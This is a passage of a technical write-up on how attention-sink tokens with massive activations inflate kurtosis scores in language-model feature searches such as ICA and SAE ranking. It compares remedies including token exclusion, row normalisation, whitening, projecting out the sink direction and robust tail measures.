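In a model with 768 channels, a word detector at 35 standard deviations (the distance estimated earlier for the "after" component) makes the vector 1.6 times as long. A cutoff of 1.5 would therefore remove the tokens the search is meant to find. A cutoff of 5 would affect only features beyond 136 standard deviations, or beyond 314 in a model with 4,096 channels. Real activations are not this uniform, but the calculation suggests cutoffs of 5 or more will rarely harm a feature and cutoffs below 2 often will.

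The norm rule can miss a weak group of sink tokens. With 4,096 channels, a vector just under five times the usual length can lie 314 standard deviations out along its own direction. If one token in 1,024 has such a vector and all of these vectors point the same way, the same formula gives that direction an excess kurtosis of about 1,000. Along a typical random direction, the vectors lie only about 5 standard deviations out, and the excess kurtosis is 0.4. The random baseline would therefore look clean even though the sink tokens' direction still topped the ranking.

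### Dropping tokens by their values in the affected channels

In LLaMA2-7B, the more strongly affected of the two channels has a value of about 2,600 at the first token and 800 at the delimiter, but less than 1 at a typical unaffected token. A threshold of 100 in that channel easily separates the affected tokens from the rest, regardless of their position or text. The channel rule is therefore the most precise one for models whose channels are known.

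*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports that a start marker in the first position always has massive activations, and always in the same channels. A researcher could therefore find these channels using an input that contains only the marker, then search real text for other tokens with large values there.

The rule misses sink tokens that use an unlisted channel, so it needs a separate list for each model and a check in each layer. A fixed threshold could also discard ordinary text in some GPT-2 models, where certain channels have large values at every token. Measuring each value against the channel's own median avoids this. Because the rule removes the extreme values of the listed channels, a score computed afterwards for one of them describes only its ordinary range.

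### Dropping tokens by the attention they receive

An attention rule drops tokens that receive more than a set share of attention, say 30 per cent. It can miss tokens with massive activations and drop tokens without them, because attention sinks and massive activations can occur separately. In the models described earlier that have sinks but no massive activations, the rule would drop tokens that don't distort a kurtosis score.

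The opposite error could occur in a billion-parameter Llama model that Owen and colleagues trained with an extra learned key in each attention head. This key belongs to no token in the text. The largest activation was still about 1,500, but most of the attention in layers 3 to 6 went to the extra key, so an attention rule applied in those layers could miss tokens with massive activations.

In a model that reads from left to right, each token is visible only to itself and later tokens, so adding up the attention each token receives favours early tokens. Averaging over the positions that can see a token instead makes the last few averages depend on very little data.

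### Leaving tokens out of the statistics or out of the input

All these rules should be applied to the recorded activations, after the model has processed the complete text. Deleting a token from the input would change the activations of every later token, because later tokens can attend to it.

Deleting the affected tokens from the input often fails to remove massive activations. If a researcher removes the first word, the second word becomes the first, and in the Llama and Qwen models tested so far, almost any token produces massive activations in that position. Oh and colleagues show that sink tokens also move easily in Mistral-7B. In their example sentence, the massive activation was on the first full stop. When they put a start marker at the beginning, the massive activation moved to the marker. When they inserted the marker after the full stop instead, both tokens had massive activations.

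Adding a start marker can still be useful if the model normally runs with one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the marker apparently concentrates the large values at position 0, which is why dropping that position works. But the marker also changes the ordinary activations, so the choice to add it has to reflect how people use the model, not only which sample is easier to clean.

Changing activations while the model is running also has side effects. Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 projection in a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B with the mean projection. The model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, but only to 2.59 when they did the same to random directions. Leaving tokens out of the recorded sample doesn't affect the model or the other tokens.

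Excluding the sink tokens doesn't remove their effect on ordinary tokens, which is part of how the model processes ordinary text. When an ordinary token attends to a sink token, attention adds a nearly fixed vector to the ordinary token's activations, scaled by the attention weight. If that weight varies a lot between tokens, it can produce a tail in the activation distribution even after the sink tokens are excluded.

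### What SAE projects leave out

Researchers who train SAEs face the same choice, and many exclude only special tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, states that "we only collect activations from tokens which are neither BOS, EOS, nor padding". BOS and EOS mark the beginning and end of a text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also excludes the start marker and padding in its experiments on Gemma 2 2B, where each document has its own start marker and is cut at 1,024 tokens.

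According to Delisle and Tan, Gemma Scope 2 (for Gemma 3) and Llama Scope (for Llama-3.1-8B) exclude the same three kinds of token. Qwen Scope drops activations of extreme length instead, but its documentation does not give the cutoff, so nobody can reproduce the sample exactly. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalise each vector.

These conventions fit some models better than others. Excluding the start marker is apparently enough to remove PC1's dominance in Llama-3.1-8B, but it may not be in Gemma 3. In layers 7 and 13 of Gemma 3 1B, Delisle and Tan found that the share of variance the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs left unexplained was about 2.1 times as large outside PC1 as overall. If those SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, as Delisle and Tan's own SAEs did, about half of the variance still lies along PC1 after the exclusion. Sink tokens that are not special tokens would explain this, but another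 direction of large variance could too.

The documentation of training software may not show whether affected tokens are excluded. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, lists context length and activation normalisation among its core options, but no option for excluding tokens. It refers readers to a configuration class for the complete list, and recommends checking a released SAE's settings in the file published with the SAE. The guide's sample run uses contexts of 256 tokens, so first tokens would make up 0.4 per cent of its data unless another setting removes them.

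A kurtosis ranking needs to exclude sink tokens from its sample even if the SAE was trained without them. The SAE's decoder vectors can still overlap with the sink direction, so any sink tokens in the sample will raise the kurtosis scores.

### What exclusion discards

A reasonable objection is that the excluded tokens contain real information about how texts open and how punctuation divides them. There is some evidence for this. Among the first tokens of passages in Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a rank correlation of −0.62 between the size of the projection on PC1 and how common the token is. Rarer first tokens tend to have larger projections, so even the largest values depend partly on the token.

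How much information exclusion loses depends on the input format. If every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's activation is always identical, because it can't attend to later tokens. Dropping it loses no information about the text, and the first real word stays in the sample. Without a marker, the activation at position 0 depends only on the token there. A researcher can study these activations by running each vocabulary item alone, which covers far more cases than the thousand or so first tokens in a typical sample. In LLaMA2-7B, excluding the affected delimiter leaves all the later full stops in the sample, so a punctuation feature loses few of its examples.

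Experiments with SAEs also suggest that excluding these tokens loses little on ordinary text. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs after removing every vector more than ten times as long as the median. On ordinary tokens in GPT-2, these SAEs left 13.4 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, against 13.6 per cent for SAEs trained on everything. The results were similarly close in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the unexplained share rose from 27.8 to 34.3 per cent. The new SAEs reconstructed the excluded tokens badly, and when their output replaced all of GPT-2's activations in the layer they were trained on, the model's prediction loss rose to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs. Directions found after exclusion describe ordinary tokens, so anyone who uses them to change a model's behaviour should leave the sink tokens' activations unchanged.

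### An order of steps

No single rule is reliable for all models, so it makes sense to combine them, starting with those that remove the fewest ordinary tokens.

1. Fix the format of the input. Use the start marker if the model normally has one, and record the length of the pieces, the packing and the side on which the software adds padding.
2. Run the model on the complete text. Then mark the first real token of each sequence, all special tokens, and every token with a massive value in an affected channel. Use the same list in every layer, so that scores from different layers describe the same tokens.
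3. Sweep a norm cutoff over the remaining tokens, for example at 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1.5 times the median length in each layer. Recompute the mean, the variance and the kurtosis at each cutoff.
4. Choose a cutoff from a range in which the scores stay flat. Scores that still change between 20 and 5 suggest leftover sink tokens, and scores that fall below 2 suggest that the cutoff has reached real features. If there is no flat range, report the whole sweep.
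5. For the highest-scoring directions, list the tokens that contribute most to the fourth moment. If new sink tokens appear among them, extend the list and repeat the calculation.
6. Report how many tokens each rule removed in each layer, along with examples of their text.

The report should give the number of tokens removed, because a rounded percentage can hide a few tokens that greatly change the kurtosis. In layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, cutoffs of 5 and 10 both removed 0.82 per cent of up to 100,000 tokens, but PC1's share afterwards was 7.91 per cent with one and 7.99 per cent with the other, so the remaining tokens can't have been identical. Two percentages that both round to 0.82 can differ by just under 0.01 percentage points, which is nearly ten tokens in 100,000. If ten sink tokens remained at 100 standard deviations, the excess kurtosis would be about 2,500.

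## Normalising the data or modelling the outliers

Excluding sink tokens keeps them from distorting a kurtosis search only if the exclusion list is almost complete. Researchers can instead keep the tokens and rescale the activations, or model the sink tokens separately. Some of these methods correct the scores of typical directions but leave the sink direction near the top of the ranking. Others remove the sink direction but also lose some information about ordinary tokens.

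### Row normalisation and ICA's convergence

Row normalisation divides each token's activation vector by its own length. The name comes from storing activations as a matrix with one token per row.

Liu and Han tested whether row normalisation helps FastICA converge. The algorithm starts from a guess for each component's direction and updates all the directions until they stop moving. Under their strict rule, a layer passes only if every component settles to within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. If a layer fails, they apply a softer rule that requires only 95 per cent of the components to settle. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed.

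| Activations in the sample | Strict rule, raw | Strict rule, normalised | Softer rule, raw | Softer rule, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, normalisation raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8 under the strict rule and from 6 to 10 under the softer one. It also cut total iterations by 11 and 7 per cent respectively. Liu and Han's headline figure, a 400 per cent increase in accepted layers, compares the 2 layers accepted under the strict rule without normalisation with the 10 accepted under the softer rule with it, so it combines the effects of both changes.

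Sink tokens may not be the only problem with raw activations. A random sample of 1,000 GPT-2 Small activations contains about two first tokens, and a sample of a million contains about 1,800, yet FastICA passed the strict rule in two layers with either sample. With 100,000 activations, normalisation didn't change the number of accepted layers. Liu and Han mention outlier channels, massive activations and attention sinks as possible causes, but their test does not distinguish between them. The test also measures only whether the directions stop moving, and a direction that separates sink tokens from the rest can be stable.

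The public ICA Lens fit for Gemma 2 2B uses row normalisation and leaves the start marker out of the sample. Its card lists exactly 50 iterations for each of the 26 layers, so the software probably stopped at a fixed limit. The card doesn't show whether the layers would have met either rule.

### The sink direction after row normalisation

Normalisation changes the length of a sink token's vector but not its direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B point in almost the same direction. Shi and colleagues compared first tokens from several tasks in Qwen3-4B and found that the tokens' vectors kept nearly the same length and direction across inputs and middle layers. Qwen3-4B has no start marker, so a shared first token can't explain this.

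We can estimate the remaining kurtosis by assuming that the ordinary tokens are spread evenly over all directions. In $d$ channels, the normalised ordinary tokens then have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ along any direction. A sink token's projection on the sink direction is 1, so $a = \sqrt d$, which is 64 for 4,096 channels. With one sink token in 1,024, the mixture formula gives the sink direction an excess kurtosis of about 650. It falls to about 490 for the 2,304 channels of Gemma 2 2B and about 190 for the 768 channels of GPT-2 Small.

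For any other direction, $a$ is $\sqrt d$ times its cosine with the sink direction. These scores are for 4,096 channels.

| Cosine with the sink direction | Distance $a$ | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 (typical random direction) | 1 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 253 |
| 1 | 64 | 650 |

Row normalisation therefore almost completely fixes the random baseline. Even the largest-overlap direction out of 32,768 random ones would score only about 0.2. But a decoder vector with a cosine of 0.3 would score 70 from the sink tokens alone, so it would look like an excellent feature compared with the baseline.

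The figure of 650 assumes that ordinary tokens are spread evenly across directions. The sink direction's score falls to about 95 if ordinary tokens vary three times as much along it as along an average direction, and rises to about 965 if they vary a third as much. A search over all directions will find a score at least as high as the sink direction's, because it can pick a direction along which ordinary tokens vary less.

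Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. With 768 channels, a normalised vector can lie at most about 28 average standard deviations from zero. If the ordinary tokens had average variance along a direction, a group of tokens at that distance would produce an excess kurtosis of at most about 190, whatever its share of the sample. The ICA component for the word "after" scored 298 in GPT-2 Small, so the ordinary tokens must vary less than average along its reading direction.

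Row normalisation also gives weak sink tokens the same weight as strong ones. In LLaMA2-7B, the delimiter's vector is less than a third as long as the first token's, but after normalisation both have length 1. With one of each in every 1,024 tokens, the sink direction has a kurtosis of about 400.

The drawback of normalisation is that it discards the length of ordinary vectors, which shrinks strong features. Suppose a word detector responds to one token in 1,000, at 35 standard deviations. If variance is spread evenly across 768 channels, the response makes the token's vector 1.6 times as long, so normalisation divides all the token's projections by 1.6. The detector's excess kurtosis falls from about 300 to about 100. With 4,096 channels, it falls only to about 230.

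### Scaling channels and whitening

Another common step is to divide each channel by its standard deviation. Whitening goes further and removes the correlations between channels too. Both apply the same invertible matrix $A$ to every token, and for any direction $v$

$$\langle v, A h\rangle = \langle A^\top v, h\rangle .$$

The projections on $v$ after the transformation are the projections on $A^\top v$ before it. Kurtosis does not depend on the length of $A^\top v$, so each direction in the new data has the same score as a direction in the old data, and the largest attainable kurtosis does not change. If the sink tokens give a direction in the raw activations a score of 1,019, some direction in the whitened activations also scores 1,019. Row normalisation can lower the maximum only because it divides each token by a different number.

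Scaling the channels doesn't change their own scores, since each channel is only multiplied by a constant. But the score of another fixed direction $v$ can change a lot, because $v$ now corresponds to a different direction in the original data.

Researchers already whiten activations for reasons unrelated to sink tokens. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, report that whitening activations before training SAEs improved interpretability measures such as sparse probing but slightly reduced reconstruction quality. They suggest making it a default step when interpretability matters more than perfect reconstruction. Anyone who whitens activations has to choose which tokens to use for the covariance matrix.

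### Estimating the covariance from ordinary tokens

Let $\Sigma_0$ be the covariance of the ordinary tokens and $\delta$ the difference between the sink tokens' mean vector and the ordinary tokens' mean vector. If the sink tokens are identical, the covariance of the whole sample is

$$\Sigma = (1-p)\left(\Sigma_0 + p\,\delta\delta^\top\right).$$

The sink tokens add variance only along $\delta$, the sink direction. The LLaMA2-7B example has an ordinary standard deviation of 0.5 and one sink token in 1,024. The sink tokens then lie about 5,900 ordinary standard deviations out along $\delta$ and raise the standard deviation in that direction by a factor of 185. They also give the two affected channels a correlation of −0.9999, even if the channels are unrelated on ordinary tokens.

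The next table compares whitening based on all tokens with whitening based on ordinary tokens. The sink tokens remain in the scored sample in both columns.

| After whitening | Covariance from all tokens | Covariance from ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens' standard deviation along the sink direction | 0.005 | 1 |
| Length of a sink token's vector | 32 | 5,900 |
| Excess kurtosis of a typical random direction | 0 | 810 |
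| Excess kurtosis of the sink direction | 1,019 | 1,019 |

The left column looks better because its random baseline is clean, but whitening achieves this by flattening the ordinary tokens along the sink direction. A feature that lies partly along this direction loses almost all of that part, and any method that depends on distances or variances will hardly detect it. If the researcher later drops the sink tokens but keeps the old whitening, the remaining data are no longer white, and ICA would search only among rotations even though the variances are far from equal.

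A search meant to describe ordinary tokens should therefore compute the mean, the covariance and the scores from ordinary tokens only. Including the sink tokens shifts the mean by about 5 standard deviations of the ordinary tokens in the most affected channel. The baseline is worst when the covariance comes from ordinary tokens but the scored sample still includes the sink tokens (right column).

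Row normalisation makes the problem much smaller. With 4,096 evenly spread channels, the sink tokens multiply the variance along their direction by 5, so whitening based on all tokens reduces the ordinary tokens' standard deviation to 0.45, compared with 0.005 without normalisation. This may be one reason normalised activations are easier to fit.

### Subtracting the mean sink vector

Since the massive activations are nearly constant, a researcher can subtract the mean vector of the labelled sink tokens from each sink token's vector. In models where first tokens and delimiters have massive activations of different sizes, each kind of token needs its own mean.

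Owen and colleagues showed that a model usually works just as well when averages replace its massive activations, but the variation around those averages can still distort kurtosis. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activations vary by about 5.5 per cent around their means. For a sink vector with a length of 2,968, subtracting the mean therefore leaves a remainder of about 160 along the sink direction, which is more than 300 times the ordinary standard deviation.

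On a typical random direction, the remainder is only about 5 standard deviations, and the excess kurtosis falls from 810 to about 2. Along the sink direction, the excess kurtosis rises from 1,019 to about 3,000, because the sink tokens, which all had nearly the same value before the subtraction, are now spread around zero. A rare group with a wide Gaussian spread has an excess kurtosis of up to about $3/p$, three times the limit for a group with a single value.

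A better version subtracts a multiple of the mean vector, chosen separately for each sink token. This works because the ratios between the affected channels are nearly fixed. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state, two channels have values of 2,622 and 1,547 at the first token and 802 and 477 at the delimiter. Scaling the first pair to fit the second leaves a remainder of only 3.3. That is still almost 7 ordinary standard deviations, enough to produce an excess kurtosis of about 1.4 in one direction if there is one such delimiter per 1,024 tokens.

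Subtraction requires the same list of sink tokens as exclusion, and each missed token does the same damage. Unlike exclusion, it keeps whatever else the sink tokens' vectors contain, but the model makes little use of this content in the middle layers because its own normalisation shrinks it to almost nothing. If the researcher normalises the rows before subtracting the mean, almost nothing remains of the sink tokens, and the result is practically the same as exclusion.

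Researchers can also train a model that needs no such correction. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value vector in its attention, so that the model could store the constant there. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations, whereas a version with an added sink token still had them. An extra learned key did not remove the massive activations from Owen and colleagues' Llama model, so this method may not work for every architecture. It also can't help researchers who want to study an existing model.

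### Removing the sink direction from every token

Instead of correcting labelled tokens, a researcher can remove the sink direction $u$ from all of them:

$$h' = h - \langle u, h\rangle\, u .$$

The main advantage of projecting out $u$ is that the researcher needs only enough labelled sink tokens to estimate it. The projection also removes the massive values of unlabelled sink tokens, as long as those values point in the same direction.

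The estimated direction has to be accurate, however. In the LLaMA2-7B example, an error of 4.6 degrees leaves the sink tokens about 7.4 standard deviations out on a typical random direction, which doubles the fourth moment. Along the direction of the error itself, an error of 0.07 degrees is enough to double it. If different kinds of sink token point in slightly different directions, the researcher may have to remove two or three directions.

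The right choice for $u$ is the difference $\delta$ between the mean vectors of the two groups, scaled to length 1. A kurtosis search tends to find the linear discriminant $\Sigma_0^{-1}\delta$ instead. That direction separates the groups best, but the sink tokens' vectors don't generally lie along it, so removing it would leave part of their offset in the data.

Projecting out the sink direction $u$ removes one dimension of the ordinary tokens' activations. A feature with a cosine of $c$ to $u$ keeps a share $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its strength. The loss is about 0.01 per cent for a feature in a random direction of a space with 4,096 channels, but more than half for a feature with a cosine of 0.9. The direction $u$ itself can't be scored, because the projected data have no variance along it.

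### Deleting the affected channels

The crudest option is to delete the channels with massive activations from every vector. In LLaMA2-7B this removes channels 1415 and 2533, or 0.05 per cent of the coordinates. Deletion doesn't require a token list, but it removes two dimensions, while the projection removes only one.

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 200 and moves these tokens 15 standard deviations along its direction. Two channels have massive activations, and channel A is the more strongly affected. The feature's direction has weight $w$ in channel A, none in the other affected channel, and the rest in unaffected channels. All channels have the same noise. The sink direction has the proportions measured in LLaMA2-7B, with a weight of 0.86 in channel A. The table gives the feature's excess kurtosis after the sink tokens are removed.

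| Weight $w$ in channel A | No loss | Sink direction removed | Both channels deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 53 | 26 | 15 |
| 0.96 | 53 | 12 | 0.9 |

Deleting a channel removes any feature that lies mostly in it from the ranking, while the projection keeps part of such a feature. Few features in a wide model should overlap this much with a particular channel, but older work suggests channels with unusually large values can contain useful information.

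*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that in GPT-2, ALBERT and two Pythia models, a simple threshold on a single outlier channel can perform some tasks almost as well as the full fine-tuned model. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) found that removing such channels harms BERT-type models and that the channels' size is related to token frequency. Both papers study channels that are large at many tokens. In GPT-2 models, these seem to overlap with the channels with massive activations, so deleting those channels is riskier in GPT-2.

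Li's intervention gives similar evidence. Holding the three most affected channels of GPT-2 at a fixed value raised its prediction loss from 3.8 to 8.3, while doing the same to random channels added at most 0.18 in any of his three models. Much of the increase in GPT-2's loss probably comes from losing the ordinary tokens' values in the three affected channels.

Deleting channels can also leave some outliers behind. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state described earlier, the fifth-largest value was 157, below the usual definition of a massive activation. If such a value occurs at every first token in a third channel, that channel still has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000 after the other two are deleted. Removing the sink direction avoids this, because the average sink vector includes every channel where sink tokens differ from the rest.

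### Fitting a mixture of two groups

A mixture model describes the data as two groups, sink tokens and ordinary tokens, each with its own mean and spread. It estimates each token's probability of being ordinary, which the researcher uses as that token's weight when computing the mean, variance and fourth moment. This replaces a fixed cutoff with gradual weighting, which helps when some tokens have only moderately large values.

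The researcher should fit the model once to the whole sample, using each vector's length or its values in the affected channels. A separate fit for each direction would hide the features the search is meant to find. If a direction detects a rare word, its projections also form a large group near zero and a small group far away, so the model would assign the word's tokens to the sink group and the feature's kurtosis would disappear.

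The researcher has to assign the tokens to groups before adding up their fourth powers. Estimating $p$ and $a$ and subtracting the sink tokens' expected contribution $pa^4$ from the fourth moment would be too imprecise. On a typical random direction in LLaMA2-7B, the sink tokens contribute about 73,000 and the ordinary tokens about 3, so a 1 per cent error in the sink tokens' contribution is more than 200 times as large as the ordinary tokens' entire contribution.

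### Giving the sink tokens their own ICA component

ICA can also model the sink tokens without labels, by giving them their own component. After whitening, ICA only has to find a rotation, which ICA Lens writes as the condition $WW^\top = I$ on the matrix $W$ of component directions. If the covariance comes from all tokens and one token in 1,024 is a sink token, each sink token has a whitened length of about 32. Rotation preserves this length, so the token's squared scores on all the components add up to about 1,023.

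ICA can divide this total in different ways. If 4,096 components share it equally, each sink token scores 0.5 on each of them, and the sink tokens add about 0.25 to the sum of the components' fourth moments. If one component takes all of it, they add about 1,000. A search for non-Gaussian components therefore strongly favours putting the sink tokens on one component. Liu and Han use log-cosh, which grows far more slowly than a fourth power, but such a component is also very far from Gaussian by that measure.

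When one component accounts for the whole total, the other components' scores on sink tokens are close to the average for ordinary tokens. Their kurtosis therefore reflects the ordinary tokens.

A ranking of fixed directions has no such step. Each candidate keeps any overlap it has with the sink direction, and finding the sink direction doesn't change any other candidate's score. Thousands of SAE decoder vectors can all have a cosine of 0.3 with the sink direction, because they don't have to be orthogonal to each other. To correct for this, the researcher would have to remove the sink direction from the data and score every candidate again.

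This is the only method for which the covariance should include the sink tokens. If the covariance were computed from ordinary tokens alone, the sink vectors would be about 5,900 long, and an error of 0.07 degrees in the sink component would be enough to disturb another component. With a covariance from all tokens, the error can reach 13 degrees before it disturbs another component.

The other components have the same drawback as the projection method. They can't respond to the average difference between sink and ordinary tokens, so a feature that lies partly along the sink direction loses that part. The sink component also responds to such a feature, but the sink tokens' much larger scores can hide the feature in a list of top examples.

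A researcher can identify the sink component by averaging each component's scores over a few known sink tokens. The average should be close to $1/\sqrt p$ in magnitude for the sink component and near zero for the others. A researcher can also check the sink component's writing direction, which in the two-group model runs exactly along $\delta$, even when the reading direction is quite different.

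Liu and Han don't describe a component of this kind, but they found several related to position. When they listed the five strongest components on the word "bank" in short test sentences, components labelled "Early Document" appeared in layers 0, 3, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B and in layers 3, 6 and 9 of Qwen 3.5 2B Base. These components also respond to ordinary words near the start of a text, so it isn't clear from the labels whether they contain the sink tokens. Computing their average scores on first tokens would resolve this.

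## Choosing a measure that rare tokens cannot dominate

A researcher can leave the data unchanged and replace the fourth moment with a statistic that depends less on extreme values. Some of these statistics barely change when one token in a thousand lies a hundred standard deviations out. But they reduce the influence of rare words as well as sink tokens, so a search that uses them also misses the features that are easiest to find with kurtosis.

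Unless a source is named, the scores below are calculated for Gaussian ordinary tokens with one sink token in 1,024.

### Trimming and capping

The smallest change is to keep the kurtosis formula and limit the values that enter it. A trimmed kurtosis drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest projections on each direction. Dropping 0.1 per cent at each end removes every sink token here, because sink tokens make up 0.098 per cent of the sample. With this trimming, a Gaussian scores −0.14 instead of 0.

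Trimming fails if sink tokens are more common than expected. In LLaMA2-7B, each piece of text can contain an affected delimiter as well as the first token, and both usually lie in the same tail. The same trim then removes the first tokens but leaves nearly all the delimiters, and a typical random direction still scores about 200.

A capped kurtosis keeps every token but moves distant ones closer. If $m$ is the median projection and $s$ is 1.4826 times the median distance from it (for a Gaussian, $s$ equals the standard deviation), each projection $z$ becomes

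$$z' = \max\!\left(-c,\ \min\!\left(c,\ \frac{z-m}{s}\right)\right),$$

and the ordinary kurtosis formula is applied to $z'$. The ordinary standard deviation would be a poor choice for $s$, because the sink tokens inflate it. With a cap of $c = 5$, the sink tokens can add at most 0.4 to the score, however far out they lie. With a cap of 10 they can add 7.6.

The cap also limits feature scores. A word that makes up one token in 1,024 can score at most 0.4 too, while a feature active on 2 or 3 per cent of tokens can score almost 4.

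### Ratios of quantiles

Quantiles depend on the order of the values, so moving the largest value further out doesn't change them. *On More Robust Estimation of Skewness and Kurtosis* (Kim and White, 2003) compares three tail measures of this general kind with ordinary kurtosis. In the formulas below, $Q(u)$ is the value that a share $u$ of the projections fall below, and the final constant sets the Gaussian score to zero.

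Moors' measure uses the octiles, which divide the sample into eight equal parts:

$$\frac{\big(Q(\tfrac78)-Q(\tfrac58)\big)+\big(Q(\tfrac38)-Q(\tfrac18)\big)}{Q(\tfrac68)-Q(\tfrac28)} - 1.23 .$$

This measure is high when the projections spread widely around the quartiles. For values in the outer eighth on each side, only their number affects the result, not how extreme they are, so the measure describes the shoulders of the distribution more than its tails.

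Crow and Siddiqui's measure reaches further out. It divides the width of the central 95 per cent of the sample by the width of the central half:

$$\frac{Q(0.975)-Q(0.025)}{Q(0.75)-Q(0.25)} - 2.91 .$$

(Kim and White's working paper prints a plus sign in the numerator, but only the difference gives their Gaussian value of 2.91.)

Hogg's measure uses averages of the tails instead of single quantiles. If $U_\alpha$ is the mean of the highest share $\alpha$ of the projections and $L_\alpha$ the mean of the lowest, it is

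$$\frac{U_{0.05}-L_{0.05}}{U_{0.5}-L_{0.5}} - 2.59 .$$

The average includes every value in the top 5 per cent, so a distant token still affects the score, but in proportion to its distance rather than to the fourth power of that distance.

Kim and White tested the measures on simulated samples with one outlier, whose size they based on the stock market crash of 1987. For Gaussian data, the outlier is about 33 standard deviations from the mean. In samples of 1,000, the typical kurtosis was between 150 and 300, depending on the underlying distribution, while the true values were between 0 and 6. The mixture formula gives about 265 for the Gaussian case. Moors' measure did not change, and Crow and Siddiqui's changed only in samples of 50, where a single value can determine the outermost quantile.

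Their real data show the same contrast. Over 5,085 trading days, the daily returns of the S&P 500 index have an excess kurtosis of 53.62, which falls to 6.80 without the day of the crash. Without that day, Moors' measure stays at 0.28, Crow and Siddiqui's stays at 1.16, and Hogg's falls from 0.77 to 0.73. The robust measures still indicate heavier tails than a Gaussian's, but much less heavy than an excess kurtosis of 53.62 suggests.

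Kim and White prefer such measures to deleting outliers by hand, because the choice of what to delete is somewhat arbitrary and analysts usually make it after looking at the data, which can invalidate later statistical tests. This objection is weaker for sink tokens, because a researcher can identify them from the affected channels and delete the same ones for every direction. It applies fully if the researcher picks inconvenient tokens to delete separately for each direction.

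### L-kurtosis

L-kurtosis belongs to a family of statistics that J. R. M. Hosking described in 1990. They are built from the expected values of small sorted samples. Suppose we draw four tokens at random and sort their projections as $X_{1:4} \le X_{2:4} \le X_{3:4} \le X_{4:4}$. The fourth L-moment compares the distance between the outer two with the distance between the middle two:

$$\lambda_4 = \tfrac14\,E\big[(X_{4:4}-X_{1:4}) - 3\,(X_{3:4}-X_{2:4})\big] .$$

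L-kurtosis is $\lambda_4/\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is half the expected distance between the values of two randomly drawn tokens. It is 0 for a uniform distribution, about 0.12 for a Gaussian and 0.24 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Weisstein notes in *L-Moment* that L-moments exist whenever the mean does and are generally less sensitive to extreme values than ordinary moments.

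A small fraction $p$ of tokens at distance $a$ adds about $pa$ to both $\lambda_4$ and $\lambda_2$, but $pa^4$ to the fourth moment. For a Gaussian, $\lambda_2$ is 0.56, so the sink tokens contribute half of the total $\lambda_2$ when $a = 0.56/p$, or about 580 standard deviations. At that distance, L-kurtosis is 0.56. But L-kurtosis is the ratio of $\lambda_4$ to $\lambda_2$, and $\lambda_4$ starts out much smaller, so it reaches twice its Gaussian value much earlier, just below 100 standard deviations. In LLaMA2-7B's raw activations, the sink tokens lie near or beyond that distance along many random directions.

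| Measure | No sink tokens | $a = 10$ | $a = 100$ | No limit on $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 7.6 | 838 | 1,019 |
| Hogg | 0 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 7.4 |
| L-kurtosis | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Kurtosis capped at 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Crow and Siddiqui | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Moors | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Sink tokens start to disturb ordinary kurtosis at about 7 standard deviations from the mean. They change the two quantile ratios only because adding tokens at the top slightly shifts the rank of all the others, so once the sink tokens lie beyond the outermost quantile, it doesn't matter how far out they are.

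The measures have different scales, so their scores need a common reference. Kim and White list values for a Student $t$ distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails on both sides: 6 on excess kurtosis, 0.46 on Hogg's measure, 0.63 on Crow and Siddiqui's and 0.10 on Moors'. Sink tokens at 100 standard deviations therefore produce a higher score than this distribution on Hogg's measure but far lower scores on the quantile ratios.

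### Log-cosh and the scale of the data

FastICA can use several functions to measure how far a projection is from Gaussian. In *On the Optimal Non-linearities for Gaussian Mixtures in FastICA*, Virta and Nordhausen list four common ones by their derivatives. Of the three relevant here, $x^3$ corresponds to the fourth power, $\tanh x$ to the log-cosh function, and $x e^{-x^2/2}$ to a bell-shaped function they call "gauss". They describe the last two as robust approximations of negentropy, a general measure of distance from a Gaussian.

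They also calculate which distribution each function recovers best. The fourth power best recovers a distribution with thinner tails than a Gaussian, which is the opposite of what a sparse feature has. This agrees with the rule of thumb in Hyvärinen's *Fast and Robust Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* (1999), which pairs the fourth power with flat distributions and the gauss function with heavy-tailed ones. In Virta and Nordhausen's simulations with the $t$ distribution mentioned above, tanh worked best.

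Log-cosh is $G(u) = \log\cosh u$. It is close to $u^2/2$ for small values and to $|u| - 0.69$ for large ones, so tokens far from zero count in proportion to their distance. After whitening, FastICA compares the average of $G$ over all tokens with 0.375, the average for a Gaussian of unit variance. Heavy tails lower the average, because a few distant tokens account for much of the fixed variance and the rest have to lie close to zero.

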